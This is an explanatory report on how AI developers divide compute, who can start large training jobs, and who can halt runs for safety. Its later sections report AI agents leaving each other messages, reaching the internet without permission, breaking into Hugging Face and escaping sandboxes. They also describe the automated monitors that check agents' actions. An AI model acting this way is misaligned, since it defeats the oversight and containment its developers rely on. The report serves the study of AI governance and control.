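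Starting runs through a continuous integration pipeline would slow the team down somewhat and create a new weak point, because anyone who could edit the pipeline, or merge a change without review, could start a job with the pipeline's permissions. The team would also have to decide whether an engineer can bypass the pipeline to fix a run that fails overnight, when no colleague is awake to approve the fix. If she has to wait, thousands of GPUs may sit idle for hours. If she can bypass it, she can do so on other nights too, and the team would have to rely on someone checking the records afterwards.

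## How compute is divided among teams, and who decides

People set each team's compute quota, which schedulers can then enforce. The decision usually passes through several managers, and those at the top may never use the scheduler themselves.

### From a budget to a quota

Suppose an AI company has 20,000 GPUs. The numbers are invented, but the sequence is typical of what the software expects.

1. The company's leaders divide the GPUs between research and serving customers. This quarter, research gets 12,000.
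2. The head of research divides the 12,000 among projects. The language team's lead gets 5,000 and a high priority, and the vision team's lead gets 2,000 and a normal priority.
3. An administrator enters these numbers in the scheduler, as a group limit in Slurm or a nominal quota in Kueue.
4. Members of the language team submit jobs. As long as the jobs fit within 5,000 GPUs, the scheduler doesn't need anything further from management.

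A company can only divide the compute it has bought or rented. Epoch AI says that OpenAI owned no significant amount of compute in 2024 and relied on cloud companies. MiniMax used only cloud services for its research, according to Denain and Wu. Companies like these make their first allocation decision when they sign a cloud contract, so the finance department may have a say in it.

Leaders' decisions about compute can be too vague to enter into the scheduler. Suppose they promise a safety team 20% of the company's 12,000 research GPUs. That could mean 2,400 GPUs all year, or 4,800 for six months and none for the other six. It could also mean the 2,400 oldest GPUs, which would do much less work. Someone has to choose an interpretation before an administrator can enter a limit, and that limit is better evidence of what the team received than the promise is.

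### OpenAI's arrangement

In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described how the company divided its compute, according to Business Insider. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, set the split between research teams and the applied teams that turn models into products. The chief scientist and the head of research divided the research share. A small operations team then moved GPUs between projects.

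The operations team may matter more than its place in this list suggests. If it can move GPUs without asking an executive, a project could gain thousands of them between management decisions.

Several of these roles changed in 2026. Simo went on medical leave in April and gave up her executive post in July to become a part-time adviser, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job*. Brockman took over product strategy during her leave. He also supervised the infrastructure buildout, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team*, so by May he was in charge of both.

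In October, Uday Ruddarraju, who had run infrastructure at xAI, took over OpenAI's compute organisation from Sachin Katti (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*). He reports to Brockman (India TV News, *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15*). When OpenAI broke up its robotics team in November, the research went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and the applied work to Brockman's organisation (Ryan, *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*).

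| Decision | 2025, as Brockman described it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Split between research and applied teams | Altman and Simo | Altman is still chief executive; Brockman may have taken over Simo's part |
| Division of the research share | Chief scientist and head of research | Chen still leads research, and Jakub Pachocki was still chief scientist in September |
| Moves between projects | A small operations team | Unclear, but the compute organisation has a new head |

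Brockman now oversees both the products that need GPUs and the organisation that supplies them. If he also helps decide how GPUs are split between products and research, Chen and Pachocki have to negotiate with someone who has a strong interest in the product side. This is an inference from the reporting lines, and Altman could be making the decision alone.

In Big Technology's April 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that OpenAI wouldn't have enough compute for even its top two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

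OpenAI researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times article in The Irish Times that draws on accounts from current and former employees. Several people close to the company said executives often refused requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or granted them too little compute to test an idea properly.

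One such dispute involved Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who left in January 2026. People close to him told the newspaper that leadership had rejected his requests for more computing power and staff, which led to a stand-off with Pachocki. Pachocki reportedly thought OpenAI's existing approach to language models was more promising than Tworek's. This fits Brockman's description of the chief scientist's role, and it shows how leaders can settle a scientific disagreement by withholding GPUs.

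Chen rejected the claim that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research. He told the newspaper that most of OpenAI's compute and investment still went to such research, which included hundreds of bottom-up projects. Both accounts could be true if Chen counts work on future language models as long-term research. Because there are so many projects, executives probably approve an amount of compute for each one and leave the individual experiments to the researchers.

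### The compute promised to Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company said it would give the team's work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the following four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both team leaders had resigned. Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to six unnamed sources, the team had never received close to that amount.

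According to these sources, the team got a much smaller share through OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra GPUs, known as "flex" compute, between budget meetings, but leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

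Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, publicly supported part of this account, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted for. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

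OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions and didn't immediately respond to Quartz's. Altman and Brockman replied publicly to Leike, but the passages Kahn quotes are about their general approach to safety and don't mention the 20%.

The promise itself was vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, and gave three possible readings. As shares of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, they work out as follows:

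| Reading | Each of the first three years | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1–2% | 14–17% |

In another statement, which ConductAtlas reproduces, OpenAI promised "20% of our compute". That amount would grow with OpenAI's total compute, whereas the July 2023 wording covered only what OpenAI had already secured. If OpenAI's compute had tripled every year, 20% of the July 2023 amount would have been less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two.

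*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an online summary of an investigation by The New Yorker, puts the team's actual share at between one and two percent, often on the oldest hardware. The figure is second-hand, but it is consistent with the accounts of Kahn's sources, who said the team got far less than 20%. Such a small share in the first year could fit the third reading, in which case OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team. That interpretation is generous, since the team apparently never heard that more compute was coming. The team fairly clearly received little compute, but how much OpenAI was obliged to give it by May 2024 is less certain.

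OpenAI would have had to renew the promise in 16 quarterly decisions to keep it through its regular budget. If it had set aside a quota for the team at the start, the team would not have had to ask for flex compute. Leadership could still have lowered the quota, but only by telling an administrator to change it, and the team would probably have noticed.

### Other developers

The Irish Times reports that researchers at other large technology companies, which it doesn't name, also apply to executives for compute. Meta's 2024 study of its research clusters is about reliability and offers little evidence of how Meta's managers chose each project's allocation.

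Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which now develops xAI's Grok models, rents some of its data-centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. SpaceX therefore has to divide its machines between its own models and those of its competitors. Anthropic's and Google's contracts with SpaceX limit how much of this capacity they can use.

None of this shows who divides compute among teams at Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic or xAI. Their arrangements may differ from OpenAI's.

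### Final runs and experiments

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, but both the spending on final runs and the total are uncertain. Epoch puts the total at $5 billion, based on press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was "amortized" over several years, meaning that OpenAI spread the cost across those years in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research compute.

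These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI also says it isn't entirely clear what the separate categories mean. But the assumption about amortisation makes little difference. With amortisation over one year instead of two, the share of final runs would be about 12%, and over three years it would be about 8%.

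The smaller number is the cost of the final runs, roughly $500 million. Epoch counted models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training a model and releasing it. For most models, it estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted that into a cost. For GPT-4.5, it had better evidence about the cluster, so it multiplied the number of GPUs by the duration and the hourly price. Taking all the low estimates together, and then all the high ones, gives

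$$40{,}000 \times 90 \times 24 \times \$1.50 \approx \$130 \text{ million},$$

$$100{,}000 \times 165 \times 24 \times \$3.00 \approx \$1.19 \text{ billion}.$$

The true cost is probably well inside this range, because the three estimates are unlikely to be all too high or all too low. The upper figure is only 24% of $5 billion, so most of the money would have gone to other work even if Epoch greatly underestimated the cost of GPT-4.5, the most expensive run in its estimate.

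Denain and Wu's figure for MiniMax, 22.6%, depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which they estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to OpenAI's, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind those models. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what already works. MiniMax may fit this pattern, but Z.ai, at 12.3%, doesn't clearly fit it.

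The OpenAI estimate is also getting old, and the split between final runs and other work may well have changed since it was made. According to Epoch, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times its 2024 total.

### Why experiments run under standing quotas

A company's leaders can discuss each final run individually, because there are only a few and each may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They can't review thousands of experiments a day, so they give teams compute quotas that stay in place until someone changes them, and let each team decide how to use its quota. If final runs take only a tenth of research spending, much of the rest probably goes to work that no executive considered individually.

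It can't make up all of the other nine-tenths, because that share also includes large runs for unreleased models, and leaders probably discussed some of those runs individually.

A standing quota can be enough for a very large run. In the example at the start of this section, the language team has 5,000 GPUs for a quarter:

$$5{,}000 \times 24 \times 91 \approx 10.9 \text{ million GPU-hours}.$$

Microsoft AI's main pre-training run took about 4.18 million GPU-hours. With its quota of 5,000 GPUs, the language team could do a run of that size in about 35 days if its GPUs were similar. The executives who gave the team those GPUs for research might never have discussed such a run. But the team would have to stop its other work for five weeks, so at least its own members would know about the run.

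The company could reduce this risk by giving teams smaller quotas and keeping the remaining GPUs in a pool that leaders release for one large run at a time. But pooled GPUs would sit idle between runs unless other jobs could use them. At $2 per GPU-hour, leaving 5,000 GPUs idle costs $240,000 a day, which gives managers a strong reason to assign them to teams in advance.

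## Which staff can start a large job alone

A team's quota may be thousands of GPUs, and one member can use all of it in a single job unless an administrator has also capped use per person or per job. No major AI developer appears to have published a list of the staff who could do this, so the answer for each role is based partly on what a few companies have documented and partly on how the software works.

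### A week on 2,000 GPUs

As an illustration, suppose a project has a quota of 2,000 GPUs on a cluster where no job can run for more than seven days. The quota is invented, but the time limit is the one Meta used on its research clusters. A researcher on the project types one command, which requests the whole quota for the full week:

$$2{,}000 \times 24 \times 7 = 336{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

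Epoch AI assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour when it estimated the cost of GPT-4.5. At those prices, the job would cost between $504,000 and about $1 million. The prices are for hardware from 2024 and early 2025, so they are only a rough guide to what a developer would pay now. A company that owns its GPUs mainly gives up the other work the GPUs could have done that week.

The job is small next to a frontier pre-training run. It would use about 8% of the GPU-hours that Microsoft AI's main run took. But it would also use an eighth of the weekly capacity of the larger of Meta's two research clusters, which is more than many research projects would ever need.

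Staff who request the GPUs may not get them. At the average utilisation Meta reported, about 2,700 of the 16,000 GPUs in its larger cluster were free. A 2,000-GPU job might just fit if the free GPUs made up whole servers. The smaller cluster had about 1,200 GPUs free on average, so the job would have to wait or displace other people's work. *Revisiting Reliability* reports that the largest jobs on that cluster used about 1,000 GPUs.

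Under Meta's rules, a higher-priority job could stop the researcher's job after it had run for two hours, so the researcher could count on only 4,000 of the 336,000 GPU-hours.

Colleagues would probably notice the job quickly. It fills the project's quota, so the next job anyone on the project submits has to wait, and that person will want to know why. By default, Slurm lets every user list everyone else's jobs, including each job's owner and number of nodes. A job this size would also stand out in the list, since jobs on 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1% of jobs at Meta.

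Someone who notices a mistake can ask the researcher, an account coordinator or an operator to cancel the job. The cost depends on how soon that happens:

| When the job stops | GPU-hours used | Cost at $1.50 to $3.00 |
|---|---|---|
| After two hours, when Meta's rules first allow preemption | 4,000 | $6,000 to $12,000 |
| The next morning, after 15 hours | 30,000 | $45,000 to $90,000 |
| On Monday morning, after a 63-hour weekend | 126,000 | $189,000 to $378,000 |
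| At the seven-day limit | 336,000 | $504,000 to $1,008,000 |

Staff who can see each other's jobs can spot an unapproved one only if they know which large jobs the project has planned. Otherwise, someone who sees a 2,000-GPU job under a colleague's name may well assume that the project lead agreed to it.

### Eight roles

The table assumes a cluster without a second approver. Job titles vary between companies, and one person may have several of these roles.

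| Role | What one person can start | What limits it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | A job up to the project's unused quota | Caps per person or job, time limits, priority | Meta documented project quotas; that one member can use a whole quota is inferred |
| Project lead | The same, and may also decide how members share the quota | The project's total quota | Inferred |
| On-call training engineer | A restart of an approved run at full size | The run's quota, and what the team expects | Meta documented manual restarts; that one engineer can decide alone is inferred |
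| Scheduler operator | A job of almost any size, after changing a limit | Available hardware, colleagues who check the records | Inferred from Slurm's manuals |
| Cluster administrator | Any job the hardware can run | Available hardware, audit logs | Inferred from Slurm's and Kubernetes' manuals |
| Cloud-account owner | New machines, and a job on them | The provider's limits, the contract, the budget | Inferred |
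| Intern or contractor | Whatever their account allows | The same limits as a researcher | Inferred |
| Service account | Whatever jobs its program submits | The account's role and quota | Inferred |

For a researcher, the most important detail is whether the organisation limits each person to less than the project's full quota. Meta's description mentions quotas for groups of users but no cap for each person, though there may have been one. Such a cap is useful in a project of 50 people, because without it one person's careless request can hold up the other 49.

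A project lead may have no more technical rights than anyone else on the project, unless the lead is also a Slurm account coordinator. But the lead usually has the authority to tell colleagues to make room for a job, which matters a lot when the job needs the entire quota.

**On-call engineers** probably start very large jobs alone more often than anyone else. For example, when Meta's engineers restarted OPT-175B by hand, they used their permission to launch jobs to continue a run the company had already approved.

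Scheduler operators and cluster administrators can change the quotas that limit everyone else, so quotas bind them mostly by convention. They still need enough working hardware. On a busy cluster, a job on 8,000 GPUs would take GPUs from other people, who would complain.

A cloud-account owner controls the company's account with a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, and can create machines there without using the company's own scheduler. OpenAI managed cloud machines directly for its largest workloads in 2018, so permissions in the cloud account may have mattered more than permissions in Kubernetes. However, providers limit how many GPUs each customer can get on request, and a developer that wants thousands on one fast network usually has to sign a contract first. One person could therefore run up a large bill alone, but would probably need the finance department's help to start a frontier-scale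 run on new machines.

Schedulers don't record whether someone is an intern, a contractor or a permanent employee. An intern whose account belongs to a project with a 2,000-GPU quota has the same launch permission as the project's other members, unless an administrator has set a lower limit. Outsiders can have accounts too. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give embedded third-party evaluators access to systems and data comparable to what its employees have. This doesn't settle whether evaluators will have launch permission, because an evaluator could have all the information an employee has without being able to submit a job.

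A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. The program might be an internal launch tool or a pipeline that submits evaluation jobs every night. These accounts can have more access than any of the people who use them, because they submit jobs for many teams. Anyone who controls the program also has that access.

### The ByteDance intern

The best-known dispute over one person's conduct on a shared training cluster involves Tian Keyu, an intern at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024, after he had worked there for three years. He was on a team that developed technology for its advertising and other commercial products, and according to eWeek, ByteDance said he had no experience with its AI Lab.

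ByteDance told all staff in a notice that November that Tian was unhappy with how his team divided its resources, according to *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The company alleged that in June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to attack the training jobs of one of the team's research projects, which wasted computing resources.

By the time of the notice, posts on Chinese social media had said that the attack affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost over $10 million. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) carried the $10 million figure in its headline. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for serious misconduct, but said the figures were greatly exaggerated. It also said that the interference hadn't affected its official projects, online services or large language models.

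Tian denied responsibility at first. A ByteDance insider told Chinese media that Tian had blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours. The company first left the matter to his university, then sued him in a Beijing court. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode (2024). Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) notes that it is unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, especially for so much.

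A few days later, a paper from Peking University and ByteDance's commercial products and technology department won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Tian was its first author, according to Yicai. Though an intern, Tian was doing some of the department's most successful research.

The outcome became widely known in October 2026, when Bloomberg interviewed Tian about his new company. The Chinese technology site IT之家 relays the interview in *挑战李飞飞*. The court found that he had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about $75,000. He also lost all the wages he had earned. The payment was one-sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had asked for. The reports don't explain how the court arrived at the amount, so it may not reflect how much compute he wasted.

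| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rumoured loss | Over $10 million | Social media; ByteDance called it greatly exaggerated |
| Damages claimed | 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million | ByteDance's lawsuit |
| Damages ordered | 500,000 yuan, about $75,000, plus the loss of his wages | The court, as Bloomberg reported |

Tian now admits that he acted wrongly, but accounts of what he did differ. IT之家 reports that he shut down a program another intern was running, to free computing power for other researchers. The Hong Kong newspaper am730, drawing on the same interview second-hand in *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元*, reports that he interfered with the training to get more computing power for himself. ByteDance referred in its notice to altered code, which sounds more serious than stopping a program. One 2024 press report said that harmful code in a shared model had made training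 results fluctuate while engineers searched unsuccessfully for the cause, but nobody at ByteDance seems to have confirmed this.

Public accounts also leave out which scheduler Tian's team used and what access he had. An ordinary Slurm user can't cancel a colleague's job, but Tian might have had wider permissions or been able to edit code that other people's jobs relied on. Either would be normal in a research team that works closely together.

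The case shows that people on a shared cluster can harm training jobs they didn't start, and that competition for GPUs can give them a motive. It is much weaker evidence about who can start a large job. ByteDance accused Tian of interfering with other people's jobs, and none of the published accounts describes him starting a large one or gives the number of GPUs he was allowed to use. Stricter separation between users' jobs and files might have prevented the interference. A second approver at launch probably wouldn't have, because the jobs were fine when their owners submitted them.

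### An account that still worked

A less famous case in Beijing is more informative about access. 星島頭條's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) retells it from an account by China's top prosecution office. In July and August 2024, a technology company told one department's staff three times to move their data to another server cluster, after which the department would lose the right to use the old one. An engineer surnamed Wang acknowledged the message. On 3 September, he logged in to the old cluster with his existing username and password, which still worked.

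He then used full administrator rights to delete another department's files. Maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours, when 89 terabytes of data were already gone, including training material and models the company had developed. AI training at that department stopped while the company tried to recover the data.

Prosecutors found that Wang had agreed to let someone outside the company run models on its machines, and concluded that he had deleted the files to make room for those models. Wang said he had thought nobody needed the files. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan, and he lost his appeal.

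The company had withdrawn Wang's permission in a group chat but not on the cluster. An auditor relying on the department's announcements would have concluded that he had no access, when he still had administrator access. The reports don't give the size of any job he or the outsider ran, so the case doesn't show that he could have started a large training run.

### Operations that need two people

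Some developers require more than one person's consent for certain operations. The clearest commitments concern model weights, which are the parameters of a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so developers treat them as one of their most valuable secrets.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, gives "multi-party approval", multi-factor authentication and detailed logging as examples of the access controls that protect the weights of unreleased models. For insider threats, it lists staff screening, staff training and monitoring for unusual activity. It also says that OpenAI restricts what running models can reach on the network.

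The framework doesn't mention requiring a second person to approve a training job before it starts. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI has no such rule, because the company describes its list of security measures as non-exhaustive. The document also deals mainly with deployed models, and a new run may be months away from producing one.

The rule about weights could indirectly affect jobs that continue training an existing model, because they have to read that model's weights. If OpenAI required a new approval each time, a researcher couldn't start such a job alone. But researchers load checkpoints constantly, so it seems more likely that the company approves a person or system once and lets later jobs proceed. A job that trains a new model from scratch doesn't read existing weights, however many GPUs it uses.

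Other developers' commitments also focus on protecting model weights. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it named two-party authorisation for access to model weights as one of its security controls. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework bases its recommended security levels largely on how hard it should be to steal a model's weights. Neither commitment is about who may start a training job.

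A sensible reason to protect weights first is that a company can't undo a theft, but it can cancel a bad training job and lose only the compute used so far. This reason is weaker if the job itself could do harm, for example because the model being trained can run code and reach other systems.

OpenAI faced that problem in July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to its research clusters after the incident. One was to "reduce standing privileges", which are access that people or programs have all the time rather than request when needed. This could reduce the number of people who can start a sensitive job at any given moment, but OpenAI doesn't say in the post whose privileges it cut or whether they included permission to start jobs.

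OpenAI also paused some work that could run code or reach the internet, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume. Someone at the company was evidently reviewing work before it ran. But this was an emergency measure for certain kinds of work, and the post doesn't show that OpenAI generally requires two people to approve a large job.

### Jobs that AI agents submit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by issuing commands and reading the results. An agent with access to a researcher's command line can use `sbatch` to submit jobs with the same launch permission as the researcher.

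If the agent uses a researcher's own account, the scheduler's records will list her as the submitter, even if she was asleep. If the agent uses a service account, the records will list the service, and the company will need other logs to find out which agent sent the request and who gave it the task. This follows from how schedulers identify users; no developer has described in detail which accounts its agents use to submit training jobs.

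Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on agents in AI research, which Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Many of them may never submit a job to a cluster, but if each started one job on eight GPUs, together they would need 240,000 GPUs. A quota that looks generous for a few hundred researchers could therefore run out very quickly.

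Anthropic also said that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Campbell (2026) explains in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic said that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous. For work to be fully autonomous, an AI system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put the solution into use, all without human involvement.

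These figures don't show how many jobs agents submit without asking for approval. A human can supervise a task by approving each command or by reading the results the next morning. Anthropic would not count a task as fully autonomous if a human assigned it and later checked it, even if the agent started a training job by itself during the task.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining AI research at Anthropic. It reported in November 2026 that human researchers remained in control and mostly used AI as a research assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Details such as job submission are hard to check in the published report because Anthropic removed a lot from it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic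 co-founder, acknowledged this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Anthropic's agents face a check that Slurm and Kubernetes don't provide. According to Mint, every action passes through an automated monitor before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. A job submission on that platform presumably goes through the monitor too, but Anthropic hasn't said whether the monitor takes into account how many GPUs a job requests.

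The monitor is software, so it isn't a second approver. Another system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a human, so people see very little of what the agents do. Adding a human check to every job would be difficult at this scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review at Anthropic had become a bottleneck by June.

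OpenAI also monitors its agents. Since August 2026, it has required automated monitoring whenever Astra, its most capable model at the time, uses tools. This presumably covers agents that use Astra to submit jobs. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects a problem. A job on 2,000 GPUs would use 1,000 GPU-hours in that time, so a prompt response to the alert would keep the wasted compute small.

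Neither company has published a cap on how much compute an agent can commit. The closest figure is from an Anthropic research project in which nine agents spent about $18,000 on compute over about 800 hours of work, according to The Next Web. The 2,000-GPU job would cost that much in three to six hours. But Anthropic may have allowed the agents to spend far more than they did.

Anthropic could probably set a separate compute limit for agents, so that an agent doesn't automatically get the full launch permission of the person it works for. For a sample week in July, it calculated that safety work took about 6% of the compute for all its AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for the part that AI drives. To calculate the second figure, it must have had some way to separate AI-driven work from the rest, which may also let it give that work its own quota.

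## Who can hold or stop a run on safety grounds

A company's leaders may decide to delay or stop a run even when the engineers and GPUs are ready. Most public evidence about who makes that decision comes from safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. These policies cover releasing models in much more detail than training them.

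### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the decision among three bodies:

- The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are leaders from different parts of the company, reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation.
- "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.
- The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

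The chief executive has most of the power in this arrangement. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group, so the group can't hold a run if the chief executive wants to go ahead. It could, however, take its concerns to the board.

The framework covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs security controls while OpenAI is developing it and further safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical needs those safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Until OpenAI has specified what would be sufficient at the Critical level, it has to "halt further development".

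This rule covers training, but applying it requires some knowledge of what the model can do, and before a run starts, OpenAI has to rely on forecasts. The framework calls for extra safeguards if OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical. But most of the required tests take place shortly before deployment, and OpenAI tests a checkpoint during training only if it thinks the unfinished model could already pose a severe risk.

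OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It has to announce the change, conclude that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, allows the company to approve a model for "continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't specify who gives that approval. If the risk is too high, the framework rules out deploying the model but doesn't state whether training would stop.

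In November, OpenAI described three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Training happens in the research stage, so the first of these reviews comes when employees want to use the model for practical work, which is too late to prevent the training run.

The board may have less power in practice than it has formally. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, writes that the Safety and Security Committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. OpenAI does not credit the decision to the board in any of its announcements about its 2026 pauses.

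### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models showed certain capabilities, but it softened this language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Whether Anthropic stops a run could therefore depend on its competitors' progress as well as its own model's capabilities.

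Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced a pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. On 31 August, however, Anthropic wrote that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks that a model practises on during training, along with the tools and software needed to attempt them. The two statements may be consistent, because a run can continue on other environments while some are paused.

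Google DeepMind's framework deals mainly with what happens after training. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. This review can block the release, but the training run has usually finished by then. The company also extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The February 2025 version left approval of the company's response to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council.

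### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times between July and October. The announced decisions affected evaluations, training and a release, and each differed in scope.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or held | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| From 19 July | Cyber evaluations, then frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access | Some work resumed fairly quickly; OpenAI reviewed the rest one workload at a time |
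| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements | Many workloads were still paused on 18 August |
| Announced 18 August | RL training on the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Announced 18 August | The largest planned frontier RL run | Restarted on 28 August |
| About 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October |
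| Late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI hoped to train further from the same base model |

The July decisions followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team had noticed in late May that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't realise how significant the team's findings were. They blocked the weakness they knew about and let the cyber evaluations resume. Agents broke into Hugging Face a few days later, and OpenAI stopped the evaluations only after a security alert on 19 July. In May, the people with the authority to stop the work didn't have the information they needed.

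The model responsible for most of the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A policy that requires tests mainly before deployment is poorly suited to such a model, which can cause harm while OpenAI is still training or evaluating it.

OpenAI first paused inference (running a model to get outputs). Pausing inference can also stop an RL run, because RL trains on outputs the model generates during the run. A company can therefore halt an RL run without separately deciding to stop training. Ordinary pre-training would continue, because it uses existing text.

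The August pause on Astra is harder to reconcile with the Preparedness Framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company then paused only the work that didn't meet its strengthened controls. Arguably, these controls were the standard the framework required, so the rest could continue. On a stricter reading, all development should have stopped until OpenAI had set out a full Critical standard. The 2025 framework lists security controls only for High models. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

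It is also unclear whether OpenAI delayed the start of its largest RL run or interrupted it after it had begun. OpenAI called the run "planned" on 18 August, but two weeks later its *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company had "restarted" it on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, so the amount of compute wasn't its only consideration.

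The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the agents escaped sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it found and resumed training after 11 days.

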